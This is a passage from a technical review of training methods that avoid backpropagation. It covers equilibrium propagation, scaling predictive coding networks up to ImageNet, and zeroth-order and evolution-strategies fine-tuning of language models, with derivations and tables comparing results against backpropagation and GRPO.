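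$$\nabla_\theta C \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}(\text{nudged state}) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}(\text{free state})\right]$$

Equilibrium propagation updates each weight using only information available at that weight, and the same circuit computes both the free state and the state nudged toward the correct output. Scellier and Bengio used it to train networks with up to three hidden layers and reached 0% training error on MNIST.

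To see why the estimate becomes exact as the nudge shrinks, let $G(\theta,\beta)$ be the total energy after settling. At a settled state, tiny shifts in the activations do not change the energy. The derivative of $G$ with respect to $\beta$ is therefore just the cost, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is the local term $\partial F/\partial\theta$. Since the order of differentiation does not matter,

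$$\nabla_\theta C = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\frac{\partial G}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \beta}\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}$$

The gradient of the cost is the rate at which the local term changes as the nudge strength $\beta$ grows from zero. This rate is approximately the difference in the local term between the two settled states, divided by $\beta$.

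In the three-weight chain, with half the squared error as the loss, the true gradient for the first weight is −1, and a nudge of size $\beta$ gives an estimate of $-1/(1+3\beta)$. A nudge of 1 gives −0.25, while a nudge of 0.05 gives −0.87. The centered version of the method nudges the output once toward the answer and once away from it, then compares the two nudged states. Its estimate is $-1/(1-9\beta^2)$, or −1.02 for a nudge of 0.05, but it requires a second round of settling.

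The free state of a predictive coding network takes very little computation to find because the forward pass produces it. All the errors in that state are zero, so it contributes nothing to the difference, and a single nudged state is enough unless the program uses the centered version.

### Why deep networks failed

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks Made Simple* (Luca Pinchetti and others, 2024) found that deeper predictive coding networks often did worse than shallow ones. Shen and Li list some of its CIFAR-10 results in *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026). The strongest variant, which updates the weights while the activations are still settling, reached 85.5% accuracy with a five-layer convolutional network but only 70.4% with ResNet-18. With backpropagation, accuracy rose from 88.1% on the smaller network to 92.8% on ResNet-18.

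Goemaere and colleagues traced the problem to the same fading signal seen in the three-weight chain. The settling rate $\lambda$ multiplies the signal once for every layer it crosses, so the first signal to reach a layer $d$ steps below the output is proportional to $\lambda^d$. With a rate of 0.1, the signal shrinks to a hundred-millionth after eight layers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a small number to an activation near 1 leaves the activation unchanged, so the layer doesn't update until a larger signal arrives. In a 20-layer network, the signal took nearly 100 steps to reach the bottom, and deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly. A program that stops earlier can leave the lower layers untrained even though the energy appears to have leveled off.

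Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, found that this fading left the early layers with energy several orders of magnitude lower than the layers near the output. They also suspected a problem near the output, where the activations drift far from their forward-pass values during settling. The network uses the forward pass at test time, so weight changes based on the drifted activations may not suit it.

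They proposed a remedy for each problem. The first gives a layer a one-time boost when the signal reaches it, which cancels the effect of the settling rate. The second updates the weights by comparing the settled activations with the original forward-pass predictions. The results below are for networks with batch normalization, which Qi and colleagues adapted to predictive coding.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 layers | CIFAR-100, 10 layers | Tiny ImageNet, 15 layers |
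|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 76.2% | 50.8% | 22.9% |
| With the boost | 83.2% | 56.2% | 18.0% |
| With forward-pass predictions | 79.4% | 60.3% | 28.6% |
| With both | 93.3% | 72.0% | 53.0% |
| Backpropagation | 92.7% | 71.3% | 53.2% |

Neither remedy alone came close to backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, but together they nearly matched it. Without batch normalization, the combination reached 42.5%, compared with 44.5% for backpropagation. All these figures are the best test accuracy during training, which slightly overstates every method's performance.

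Francesco Innocenti trained much deeper networks on easier tasks. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), Innocenti found that settling becomes harder as networks get wider and, especially, deeper, and that activations in the forward pass tend to vanish or explode. By rescaling the layers, Innocenti was able to train fully connected networks with shortcuts and up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Shen and Li point out that the CIFAR-10 results were far from the state of the art because the networks had no convolutional layers. According to Goemaere and colleagues, the signal still fades in these networks.

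Goemaere and colleagues removed the fading with a method, first published under the title *Error Optimization*, that adjusts the errors instead of the activations. The program runs the network forward, adding each layer's current error to its prediction, then uses reverse-mode differentiation to find how all the errors should change, so every layer gets a signal at the first step. The settled state is the same as in standard predictive coding, but a 20-layer linear network reached it more than 100 times faster.

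| Network | Test | Standard predictive coding | Error-based version | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| VGG-9 | CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| VGG-5 | CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| VGG-9 | CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 61.4% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 22.8% | 68.5% | 69.9% |

These networks trained with a squared-error loss. The ResNet-18 figures for standard predictive coding come from the 2024 benchmark because Goemaere and colleagues found that network unstable. The error-based version closed most of the gap but still trailed by 5 points with VGG-9 on CIFAR-100. *Error Highways* (2026) proposes another remedy, feedback paths that skip layers.

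### Full ImageNet

Until 2026, the largest tests of predictive coding used Tiny ImageNet, and those of equilibrium propagation used ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined the two methods to train a network with eight convolutional and two fully connected layers on full-size ImageNet images. The company Rain AI, where all three researchers worked, funded the research together with the British research agency ARIA.

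| Network and training method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Time on one A100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, centered nudging | 66.19% | 86.77% | 18 days |
| 10 layers, random nudging | 65.27% | 85.98% | 10 days |
| 10 layers, backpropagation | 67.65% | 87.80% | 36 hours |
| With skip connections, centered nudging | 66.08% | 86.68% | not reported |
| With skip connections, backpropagation | 67.60% | 87.9% | not reported |

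Random nudging pushes the output toward or away from the answer, at random for each training example, so it needs only one settled state. The skip-connection variant adds shortcuts from layer 2 to layer 5 and from layer 5 to layer 8. Kerjan and colleagues do not report repeated runs on full ImageNet, but the gap to backpropagation was almost the same in both networks, so it is probably real. In a five-layer network, equilibrium propagation had been within half a point of backpropagation on every task, including ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, where it reached 40.0% and backpropagation 40.2%.

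Kerjan and colleagues let the network settle with a step size of 1, so the signal did not fade by a constant factor at every layer. Each iteration updated the even-numbered layers and then the odd-numbered ones, because updating all the layers at once worked badly. The signal could then move down two layers per iteration, so it needed five iterations to cross the network. The researchers used ten, by which point the energy was barely changing. In the five-layer network, any number of iterations from four up worked about equally well, with nudges from 0.0002 to 0.1.

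The energy often ended higher than it started, so the settled state was generally not the lowest-energy state. This does not invalidate the method, because the derivation requires only that small shifts in the activations no longer change the energy.

The experimenters also compared nudging with clamping, the more common choice for predictive coding. Clamping fixes the output at the right answer or part of the way there:

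$$h_L = (1-\beta)\,h_L^{\text{free}} + \beta\, y$$

where $y$ is the answer. Nudging instead lets the output settle under a pull from the cost function, and the experimenter can choose that function. With clamping, the weight changes do not generally follow the gradient of any cost, however small $\beta$ is. In the five-layer network, the two approaches performed about equally on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, nudging with the cross-entropy loss was clearly better than clamping, except when the program always nudged toward the answer. Nudging with a squared-error cost also fell behind, so the choice of cost function explains much of the advantage.

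The 10-layer network had no batch normalization and was much shallower than the best image networks, which also limits the baseline's accuracy. Backpropagation reaches about 70% with ResNet-18 and 75% with the original VGG-16. Kerjan and colleagues expect deep ResNets with batch normalization to score higher but take much longer to settle.

### Is this an alternative to backpropagation?

Whether the ImageNet result counts as training without backpropagation depends on how backpropagation is defined. The method never sends an error through the whole network in a single backward pass, and each layer needs only its own activations and those of its neighbors. But with a small nudge, the activations stay close to their forward-pass values, and the settled errors approach those that backpropagation would compute. As with Kolen-Pollack learning's success on ImageNet, a different mechanism therefore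 arrives at nearly the same gradient.

On a digital chip, this mechanism has most of the same engineering problems as backpropagation. It still requires weight transport and suffers from backward locking, and the program must store every layer's activations while they settle.

Predictive coding could still be worthwhile if full settling gave better updates than the gradient. In Innocenti's analysis, predictive coding implicitly uses information about the curvature of the loss, which could help it learn faster. Goemaere and colleagues cite earlier work by Yuhang Song and others that found advantages when data arrive one example at a time or tasks come in sequence. However, Innocenti acknowledges that experiments have not consistently shown the benefits.

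Staying close to the gradient also tended to work better at larger scale. When Goemaere and colleagues tuned their method, the best settings consistently made it approximate backpropagation. With a single settling step, all the errors start at zero, so the step sets them to backpropagation's error signals times a constant. Nudging, which follows the gradient when the nudge is small, beat clamping on the harder task. One of the remedies Qi and colleagues needed also tied the weight changes to the forward pass.

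The error-based version of predictive coding uses backpropagation even more directly. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes each settling step as a forward pass followed by one backpropagation of the output loss to every error. Goemaere and colleagues argue that the method is still predictive coding, because the backward pass only helps find the settled state and the weight changes are local. That distinction matters for studying the theory, but the method still runs backpropagation several times per weight update.

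In July 2026, Shen and Li replaced that backward pass with a calculation inside each layer. A typical layer applies a linear operation $W$, then normalization, then a nonlinear function. If the normalization settings stay fixed during settling, the layer's transposed Jacobian acts on an error $v$ as

$$J^{\top}v = W^{\top}\big(s \odot \sigma'(a) \odot v\big)$$

where $s$ is the scale that normalization applies to each channel. Every factor is available at the layer, provided that it can use the transpose of its own forward weights. The table compares the resulting method with backpropagation.

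| Network | Test | Shen and Li's method | Tuned backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-9 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| VGG-9 | CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 61.1% | 59.2% |

The Tiny ImageNet figures come from a single run. The 2024 benchmark had better backpropagation results for ResNet-18, up to 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on CIFAR-100. Shen and Li did not test full ImageNet.

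Their formula is the ordinary chain rule for one layer. The program also keeps the slopes from the forward pass while the errors settle, so fully settled errors follow exactly the same rule as backpropagation's errors. The differences from backpropagation come from an approximation for max-pooling, limits on the size of errors and weights, and incomplete settling. Shen and Li suggest that settling may slightly protect against overfitting, but they did not test this. VGG-5 reached 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a single sweep from top to bottom and 88.3% with 20 sweeps, so repeated settling added little.

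They also claim that feedback alignment failed because it left out the slopes and the normalization scale, but their own tests suggest that mismatched weights are the more likely cause. Removing the slopes lowered VGG-5's accuracy from 88.3% to 81.6%, while replacing the transposed weights with random ones lowered it to 27.4%. The original feedback alignment rule, from Lillicrap and colleagues, included the slopes and still failed on deep convolutional networks.

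Some networks with the same name do not settle. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) describes predictive brain networks in which each level of a hierarchy learns to predict its future input and no gradients pass between levels. This method is closer to the local objectives of the previous section. The main version matched or exceeded two standard image networks in similarity to human visual cortex activity, but this similarity does not measure task performance.

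### The cost of settling on a GPU

The ImageNet network took a long time to train mainly because of its settling iterations. Each iteration runs every layer forward and sends every error down one layer, which takes about two thirds of the compute of a normal training step, by the three-way split used earlier. Ten iterations, plus the initial forward pass and the weight update, take about as much compute as 7 normal steps. Centered nudging settles twice, which raises the total to about 14. The measured training times were 6.7 and 12 times as long as backpropagation's. Kerjan and colleagues think better software could speed up their code, but it would not remove the extra operations.

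The ratio is worse for deeper networks. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of iterations was about equal to the number of layers, which lets the signal reach the bottom layer. If a 96-layer network followed the same rule, even random nudging would take about 65 times as much computation as backpropagation. With half as many iterations, the minimum for the signal to reach the bottom, it would still take about 33 times as much.

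Supporters of predictive coding often argue that all layers can settle in parallel. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) measures speed by counting sequential matrix multiplications. With $T$ settling steps, predictive coding needs $2T$ of them, while backpropagation through $L$ layers needs $2L-1$. Researchers typically use about five settling steps per layer, so a 10-layer network would need 100 sequential multiplications, compared with 19 for backpropagation, even if every layer ran in parallel. Current software does not run the layers in parallel efficiently, so in practice running time grows with the square of the depth.

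Pinchetti and colleagues reduced the number of steps by starting closer to the settled state. Their program groups training images by class, then starts each image from the average settled activations for its class in the previous batch. This made training up to five times faster by their measure, and they describe the efficiency as comparable to backpropagation's. But the measure doesn't account for how much work the layers do in parallel, and class averages are most useful when there are few classes. For other tasks, they propose a memory that retrieves a suitable starting point.

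Settling steps also slow Shen and Li's method. With 20 sweeps, an epoch took 22 seconds for VGG-5 and 57 seconds for ResNet-18, compared with 7 and 13 seconds for backpropagation.

### Letting physics do the settling

The case for these methods is much stronger on analog hardware, because an electrical circuit can settle by itself and nobody has to simulate the process step by step. *PotentialEP* (2026), which applies equilibrium propagation to generative models of CIFAR-sized images, makes this argument for predictive coding. Each term in the energy involves only a layer and the one before it, so a physical system could in principle settle on its own and supply all the information needed to update the weights.

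Backpropagation is poorly suited to such hardware. Qi and colleagues explain that its backward calculations must match the forward ones precisely, and small fluctuations in a noisy device can build up into large errors. Equilibrium propagation doesn't need a separate backward circuit because it compares two states of the same device.

The device still has to measure the difference between those states. In the three-weight chain, a nudge of 0.05 moves the first layer's activation by only about 4%. In theory, a smaller nudge gives a more accurate gradient, but the change it produces is harder to detect. Kerjan and colleagues got good results with nudges as small as 0.0002, but in a digital simulation, which has far less noise than an analog circuit.

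Researchers have used equilibrium propagation or related methods to train physical resistor, memristor and elastic networks and a quantum-computing company's Ising machine, but only at very small scales. Goemaere and colleagues say that no analog hardware for predictive coding exists yet. Their error-based version of predictive coding would not run directly on such hardware, though it could help engineers simulate a design before building it.

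Kerjan and colleagues are similarly cautious about predictive coding as a hardware design. They used it because its free state is an ordinary forward pass, which allows a direct comparison with backpropagation. From the small gap on ImageNet, they infer that earlier difficulties in scaling equilibrium propagation may have come more from the physical networks than from the training method. The experiment supports this for a precise 10-layer simulation, but does not show how well the method would work with noise or mismatched components.

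### Transformers and language

Equilibrium propagation trains networks that settle by minimizing an energy function. An ordinary transformer has no such function, so it must be redesigned. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) built a transformer-like attention mechanism from modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve stored patterns by settling. In 2026, Høier, Kerjan and Scellier presented *Training a Convergent Energy Transformer with Equilibrium Propagation* at an ICLR workshop.

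*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) adapts the convergent energy transformer to its own task and gives the energy in full. Each token has an adjustable state $z_t$, from which the network computes a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The attention part of the energy is

$$E_{\text{attention}} = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_t \log \sum_s e^{\gamma\, q_t \cdot k_s}$$

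where $\gamma$ controls how strongly attention concentrates on the best matches. Lowering this energy pulls each query toward a weighted average of the keys, and the weights have the same softmax form as in normal attention. Other terms tie the states to the input tokens, store learned patterns and produce the output. Unlike a standard transformer, this design has no separate value weights.

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. A resistor network, tested in the same study in place of the transformer, could not learn the version of the task meant to require this ability. This fits Kerjan and colleagues' view that the choice of physical network can limit what equilibrium propagation achieves.

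Qi and colleagues note that researchers have applied predictive coding to natural language processing, but leave testing their own method on small transformers to future work. Innocenti wrote in October 2025 that it was unknown whether predictive coding could train transformers. Shen and Li's formula covers the feedforward half of a transformer block, but attention is more complicated, and they left experiments with it for later. All the tests of deep predictive coding networks described above used images, so they provide no compute exponent for language to compare with backpropagation's.

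## Random perturbations and evolution strategies on language models

A network can also learn from forward passes alone. The program changes all the weights slightly at random, measures how the loss or reward changes, and moves the weights in the directions that improved it. Researchers have fine-tuned language models with up to 66 billion parameters this way, and on smaller models the method has sometimes matched reinforcement learning that uses backpropagation. Training a language model from scratch has gone much worse, and the best results come from networks with only a few million parameters.

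### Three ways to use a random direction

The simplest method is the two-point zeroth-order estimate. The program picks a random direction $v$, with one number for each weight, and runs the network with the weights $\theta$ shifted a small distance $\epsilon$ along $v$ and then the same distance the other way:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}\,v$$

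The fraction is the slope of the loss along $v$. In the two-weight chain, the true gradient was (−2, −0.5). Along the direction (1, 1), the slope is −2.5, so the estimate is (−2.5, −2.5), which has the right signs but the wrong proportions. Along (1, −1), the slope is −1.5, so the estimate is (−1.5, 1.5), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. The average of the two estimates is exactly the true gradient, (−2, −0.5).

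A forward gradient uses the same formula but computes the slope exactly, using forward-mode differentiation, which GrAPE also uses to train its feedback tables. According to *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025), this takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary forward pass.

Evolution strategies test a population of $N$ perturbed copies of the network. Each copy $i$ gets a reward, which the program rescales so that the population's average is zero. The update is

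$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,v_i$$

where $R_i$ is the rescaled reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Copies that did better than average pull the weights toward them, and the others push the weights away. The reward can be anything a program can score, such as whether a final answer is correct. The copies can run on separate machines that exchange only their rewards, since each machine can recreate the others' perturbations from their random seeds.

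### The penalty for size

All three methods get one number from each direction, and a large network has billions of weights. Let $G$ be the true gradient and $n$ the number of weights, and let the entries of $v$ be independent normal random numbers with variance 1. For a small $\epsilon$, each estimate is $(v \cdot G)\,v$. This averages to $G$, but any single estimate is nearly all noise, because $v$ points almost entirely in directions unrelated to $G$. For an average over $K$ directions, the expected squared error is

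$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}-G\|^2 = \frac{n+1}{K}\,\|G\|^2$$

as Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show for one table of weights. The estimate's component along $G$ has an average length of $\|G\|$, while its expected squared length is $\|G\|^2$ plus this error. Its alignment with the true gradient is therefore about

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(n+1)/K}}$$

An alignment of 0.5 takes about $n/3$ directions. For GPT-3, that is 58 billion directions per update, with two forward passes for each. This is hardly better than nudging every weight in turn. Forward gradients have the same problem because their directions are still random, even though they compute the slope along each one exactly.

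A program can use fewer directions and take smaller steps, but it then needs more steps. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on the learning rate that is lower than the limit for the true gradient by a factor of $1+(n+1)/K$, where $n$ is the number of weights and $K$ is the number of directions. With a million weights and one direction, the steps must be about a million times smaller. Each forward pass also takes more compute in a larger model. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, point out that the compute for an update of fixed quality therefore grows with the square of the number of parameters.

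### Why fine-tuning may escape it

Malladi, Gao and colleagues gave a reply to this argument when they introduced MeZO, a two-point method for fine-tuning, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023). Noise in the update does harm only where the loss is curved. If $H$ is the table of the loss's second derivatives, a step of size $\eta$ along a one-direction estimate changes the loss on average by about

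$$-\eta\,\|G\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\|G\|^2\,\text{tr}(H) + 2\,G^{\top} H G\Big)$$

The trace $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all $n$ directions. If they all equal $\lambda$, the bracket is $(n+2)\,\lambda\,\|G\|^2$ and the full penalty for size applies. If only $r$ directions have this curvature, the rest are flat, and the gradient lies among the curved ones, $r$ replaces $n$. A billion-parameter model with 1,000 curved directions would then need roughly 1,000 times as many steps as gradient descent, instead of a billion times. The noise is no better aligned with the gradient, but most of it moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss.

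A pretrained model plausibly meets this condition, because it already has most of the abilities that the new task needs. Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on models with up to 66 billion parameters. According to a summary by Panchal and colleagues, MeZO used a twelfth of the memory of standard backpropagation and came within 5% of its accuracy.

There is less reason to expect the condition to hold in pretraining. Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models*, compared GPT-2's gradients during fine-tuning and pretraining. During fine-tuning on Shakespeare, the gradients soon became concentrated in a handful of directions. During pretraining, they spread out until the number of directions with substantial strength reached roughly 30% of a layer's width. This evidence is indirect because Malladi and colleagues' argument concerns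 the curvature of the loss, not the spread of the gradient, but the training results agree with it.

Allaire and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small, with 125 million parameters, on web text for 10,000 steps. Their method, KronZO, tries 33 random directions at each step and keeps only the best one. The loss started at about 11 and fell to 6.95 with KronZO, 8.62 with MeZO, and 3.50 with backpropagation using plain stochastic gradient descent. These losses correspond to a perplexity of about 1,040 for KronZO and 33 for backpropagation. Each KronZO step also took 25 times as long as a backpropagation step, though it used a third of the memory. With the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, backpropagation's final loss improved to 2.85, while KronZO's worsened to 8.21. Allaire and colleagues attribute KronZO's worse result to a random direction being less likely to line up with the gradient in a larger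 model.

*EA4LLM* (2025) describes evolution strategies as a way to pretrain models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and reports that loss fell steadily with a population of only 30. By the formula above, the alignment for the largest model would be about 0.00003. The falling loss does not show that such a run would produce a useful language model.

### EGGROLL and the million-member population

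The obvious remedy is a much larger population, which ordinary evolution strategies cannot run efficiently. Every copy needs its own full set of perturbed weights, and a graphics chip spends most of its time moving those weights around. In November 2025, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, which makes each perturbation from two thin tables of random numbers. In the simplest case these are single columns $a$ and $b$, and a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$ computes

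$$(W+\sigma\,a b^{\top})\,x = Wx + \sigma\,a\,(b^{\top}x)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation. All the copies share the table $W$, so the chip can process them together, and each copy adds only a cheap correction. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model, about a hundred times faster than the ordinary method with large populations. The update is not restricted to simple patterns, since it adds up many different perturbations.

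EGGROLL reduces the computation needed to test each direction but not the number of directions needed. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that its low-rank perturbations raise the squared error by only 0.098% for a layer of that size, but the factor of $n$ remains.

To show that the method could pretrain a language model, Sarkar and colleagues designed one that is hard to train with backpropagation. It is a recurrent network with 6 layers, a width of 256, and weights that are all 8-bit integers. Its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that grow too large. They trained it on MiniPile, a small, varied text collection, to predict text one character at a time, with 16 sequences per step. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and even the largest ran on a single chip. The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte. A population of 2, which resembles MeZO, did far worse on the same data.

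A transformer with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. However, it used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same small batches, and transformers usually train much better with Adam or a similar optimizer, which is the normal choice. The networks also had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. Both losses are also high compared with GPT-2 Small's 3.50 under backpropagation, which equals a little over 1 bit per byte at about four and a half bytes per token, though that result was on different text and with a far larger network.

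The model's small size helps explain why the experiment worked. A transformer with these dimensions has about 4.7 million weights outside its embeddings. If the recurrent network was similar in size and the population was half a million pairs of opposite perturbations, the formula gives an alignment of about 0.3. The same population would give 0.002 for a model with 100 billion parameters.

Chaubard and colleagues later compared forward-only methods with one another at equal compute. They trained recurrent networks with 8.44 million parameters on educational web text for about 150 GPU-hours each. Their version of EGGROLL reached a loss of 2.21 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the two-point method reached 2.00 with 64 directions per step. Using 1,024 directions made each gradient estimate much more accurate but left compute for fewer updates, and the loss was again 2.00.

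The best result, 1.76, came from splitting the model into two halves that trained separately on different parts of the text. Each half had its own loss, so perturbations to one added no noise to the other, but the halves cannot learn shared features. Splitting the model into 256 parts cut the error of the estimates by more than 99%, but took far more GPU-hours than two parts to reach a similar loss. Chaubard and colleagues used about 80,000 GPU-hours across their experiments, on models of up to 8.44 million parameters.

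### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on rewards suits evolution strategies much better. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the weights of Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of just 30. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, reinforcement learning methods in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the better answers more likely. Every method used the same number of scored examples.

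| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, better of two settings | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
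| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies performed best on every model. In a second task, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols unless they were also penalized for differing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not, even without that penalty.

With 30 directions and 7 billion weights, the formula gives an alignment of less than 0.0001, so these gains are surprising unless fine-tuning depends on few directions, as Qiu and colleagues also suggest. Reinforcement learning is also a weaker baseline than ordinary backpropagation on a known loss, because it estimates its gradient from a few scored answers and adds randomness at every token. In evolution strategies, each perturbed copy answers deterministically.

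The size of the advantage did not replicate. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' code with a different implementation of GRPO. The table shows both sets of Countdown results.

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
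|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better in the second study, which suggests that the first used a weak GRPO baseline, although differences in evaluation may also have contributed. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than 3 or 4 points, but by 22 on Countdown with Llama.

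They also found that evolution strategies damaged abilities the model already had. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10%, while it stayed stable with GRPO. Most of the gain on Countdown came in the first 200 iterations, but the damage kept growing. After 500 iterations, the weights had moved about a thousand times as far as with GRPO. The dimension argument may explain the damage, since nearly all of each update is noise, and directions that do not matter for Countdown may matter for something else. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger population would reduce the noise.

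Evolution strategies have remained competitive in larger runs. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. After 12 hours on 32 chips, a 14-billion-parameter version improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. They had no GRPO result for that model because the Adam optimizer's extra memory use made GRPO infeasible on their hardware. Recurrent models give EGGROLL an advantage because they leave more memory free for the population. With Qwen transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally.

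Two later methods make better use of each evaluation. Kaya and Hashemi compared each copy with the average of the others instead of with its opposite, which halves the number of evaluations per direction. With a 14-billion-parameter model and the same training time, their method scored 7.9 points higher than EGGROLL on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to problems that were informative at the model's current level. Its GSM8K accuracy, averaged over five models, was 73.5%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary evolution strategies and 73.3% for GRPO. Sun and colleagues also report that it used less time and memory than GRPO did when GRPO trained only small added weights.

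### Against memory-saving backpropagation

When the loss has a usable gradient, forward-only methods compare much less well with backpropagation. Panchal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had measured these methods' memory savings against standard backpropagation and ignored recomputation. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on question answering, classification and mathematics. To help the forward-only methods, they froze the original weights and trained only the smallest possible set of added ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The memory and compute figures are for AGNews, a task of sorting news articles into four topics.

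| Method | AGNews | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | GSM8K | Memory | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.5% | 51.6% | 27.3% | – | – |
| Backpropagation with recomputation | 94.2% | 88.3% | 54.3% | 11.7 GB | 1 |
| Two-point estimate, 1 direction | 73.6% | 57.1% | 36.3% | 6.0 GB | 3.9 times |
| Two-point estimate, 10 directions | 86.7% | 60.0% | 35.8% | 6.0 GB | 37 times |
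| Forward gradient, 1 direction | 80.5% | 60.7% | 37.7% | 12.2 GB | 3.2 times |

The two-point method halved the memory but used nearly four times the compute to reach much lower accuracy. Forward gradients saved no memory. Averaging ten directions helped on AGNews but raised compute almost tenfold. The gap widened in tests with more trainable weights. Panchal and colleagues also wrote their own faster code for forward gradients and tested it separately on a tiny network. It still took nine times as long as backpropagation to converge and reached a much worse result, so the problem lies mostly in the algorithm rather than the software.

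Forward gradients may still be useful in unusual cases. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes one such case, very long calculations made of simple steps, where recomputation saves little memory and forward mode's memory use does not grow with length. The two-point method can also work when derivatives are unavailable, as with rounded weights or a reward from an outside tool.

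Forward-only training has reached the scale of useful language models only in fine-tuning, where it can rival reinforcement learning on models with several billion parameters. The Qwen, Llama and RWKV models in these experiments had all been pretrained with backpropagation, which used most of the compute and is probably why so few random directions were enough. The best language results from forward-only pretraining come from models with under 10 million parameters, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a higher loss than the 125-million-parameter one.

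## The results side by side, and how much backpropagation remains in them

The strongest language result for any alternative to backpropagation came in September 2026, from a method that keeps most of it. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers with up to 2 billion parameters without sending errors through the whole network. They split the 24 layers into two or four modules. Every module except the last gets a small helper network, which predicts the next token and is discarded after training. Backpropagation carries the helper's error through the helper and its module, but not into earlier modules.

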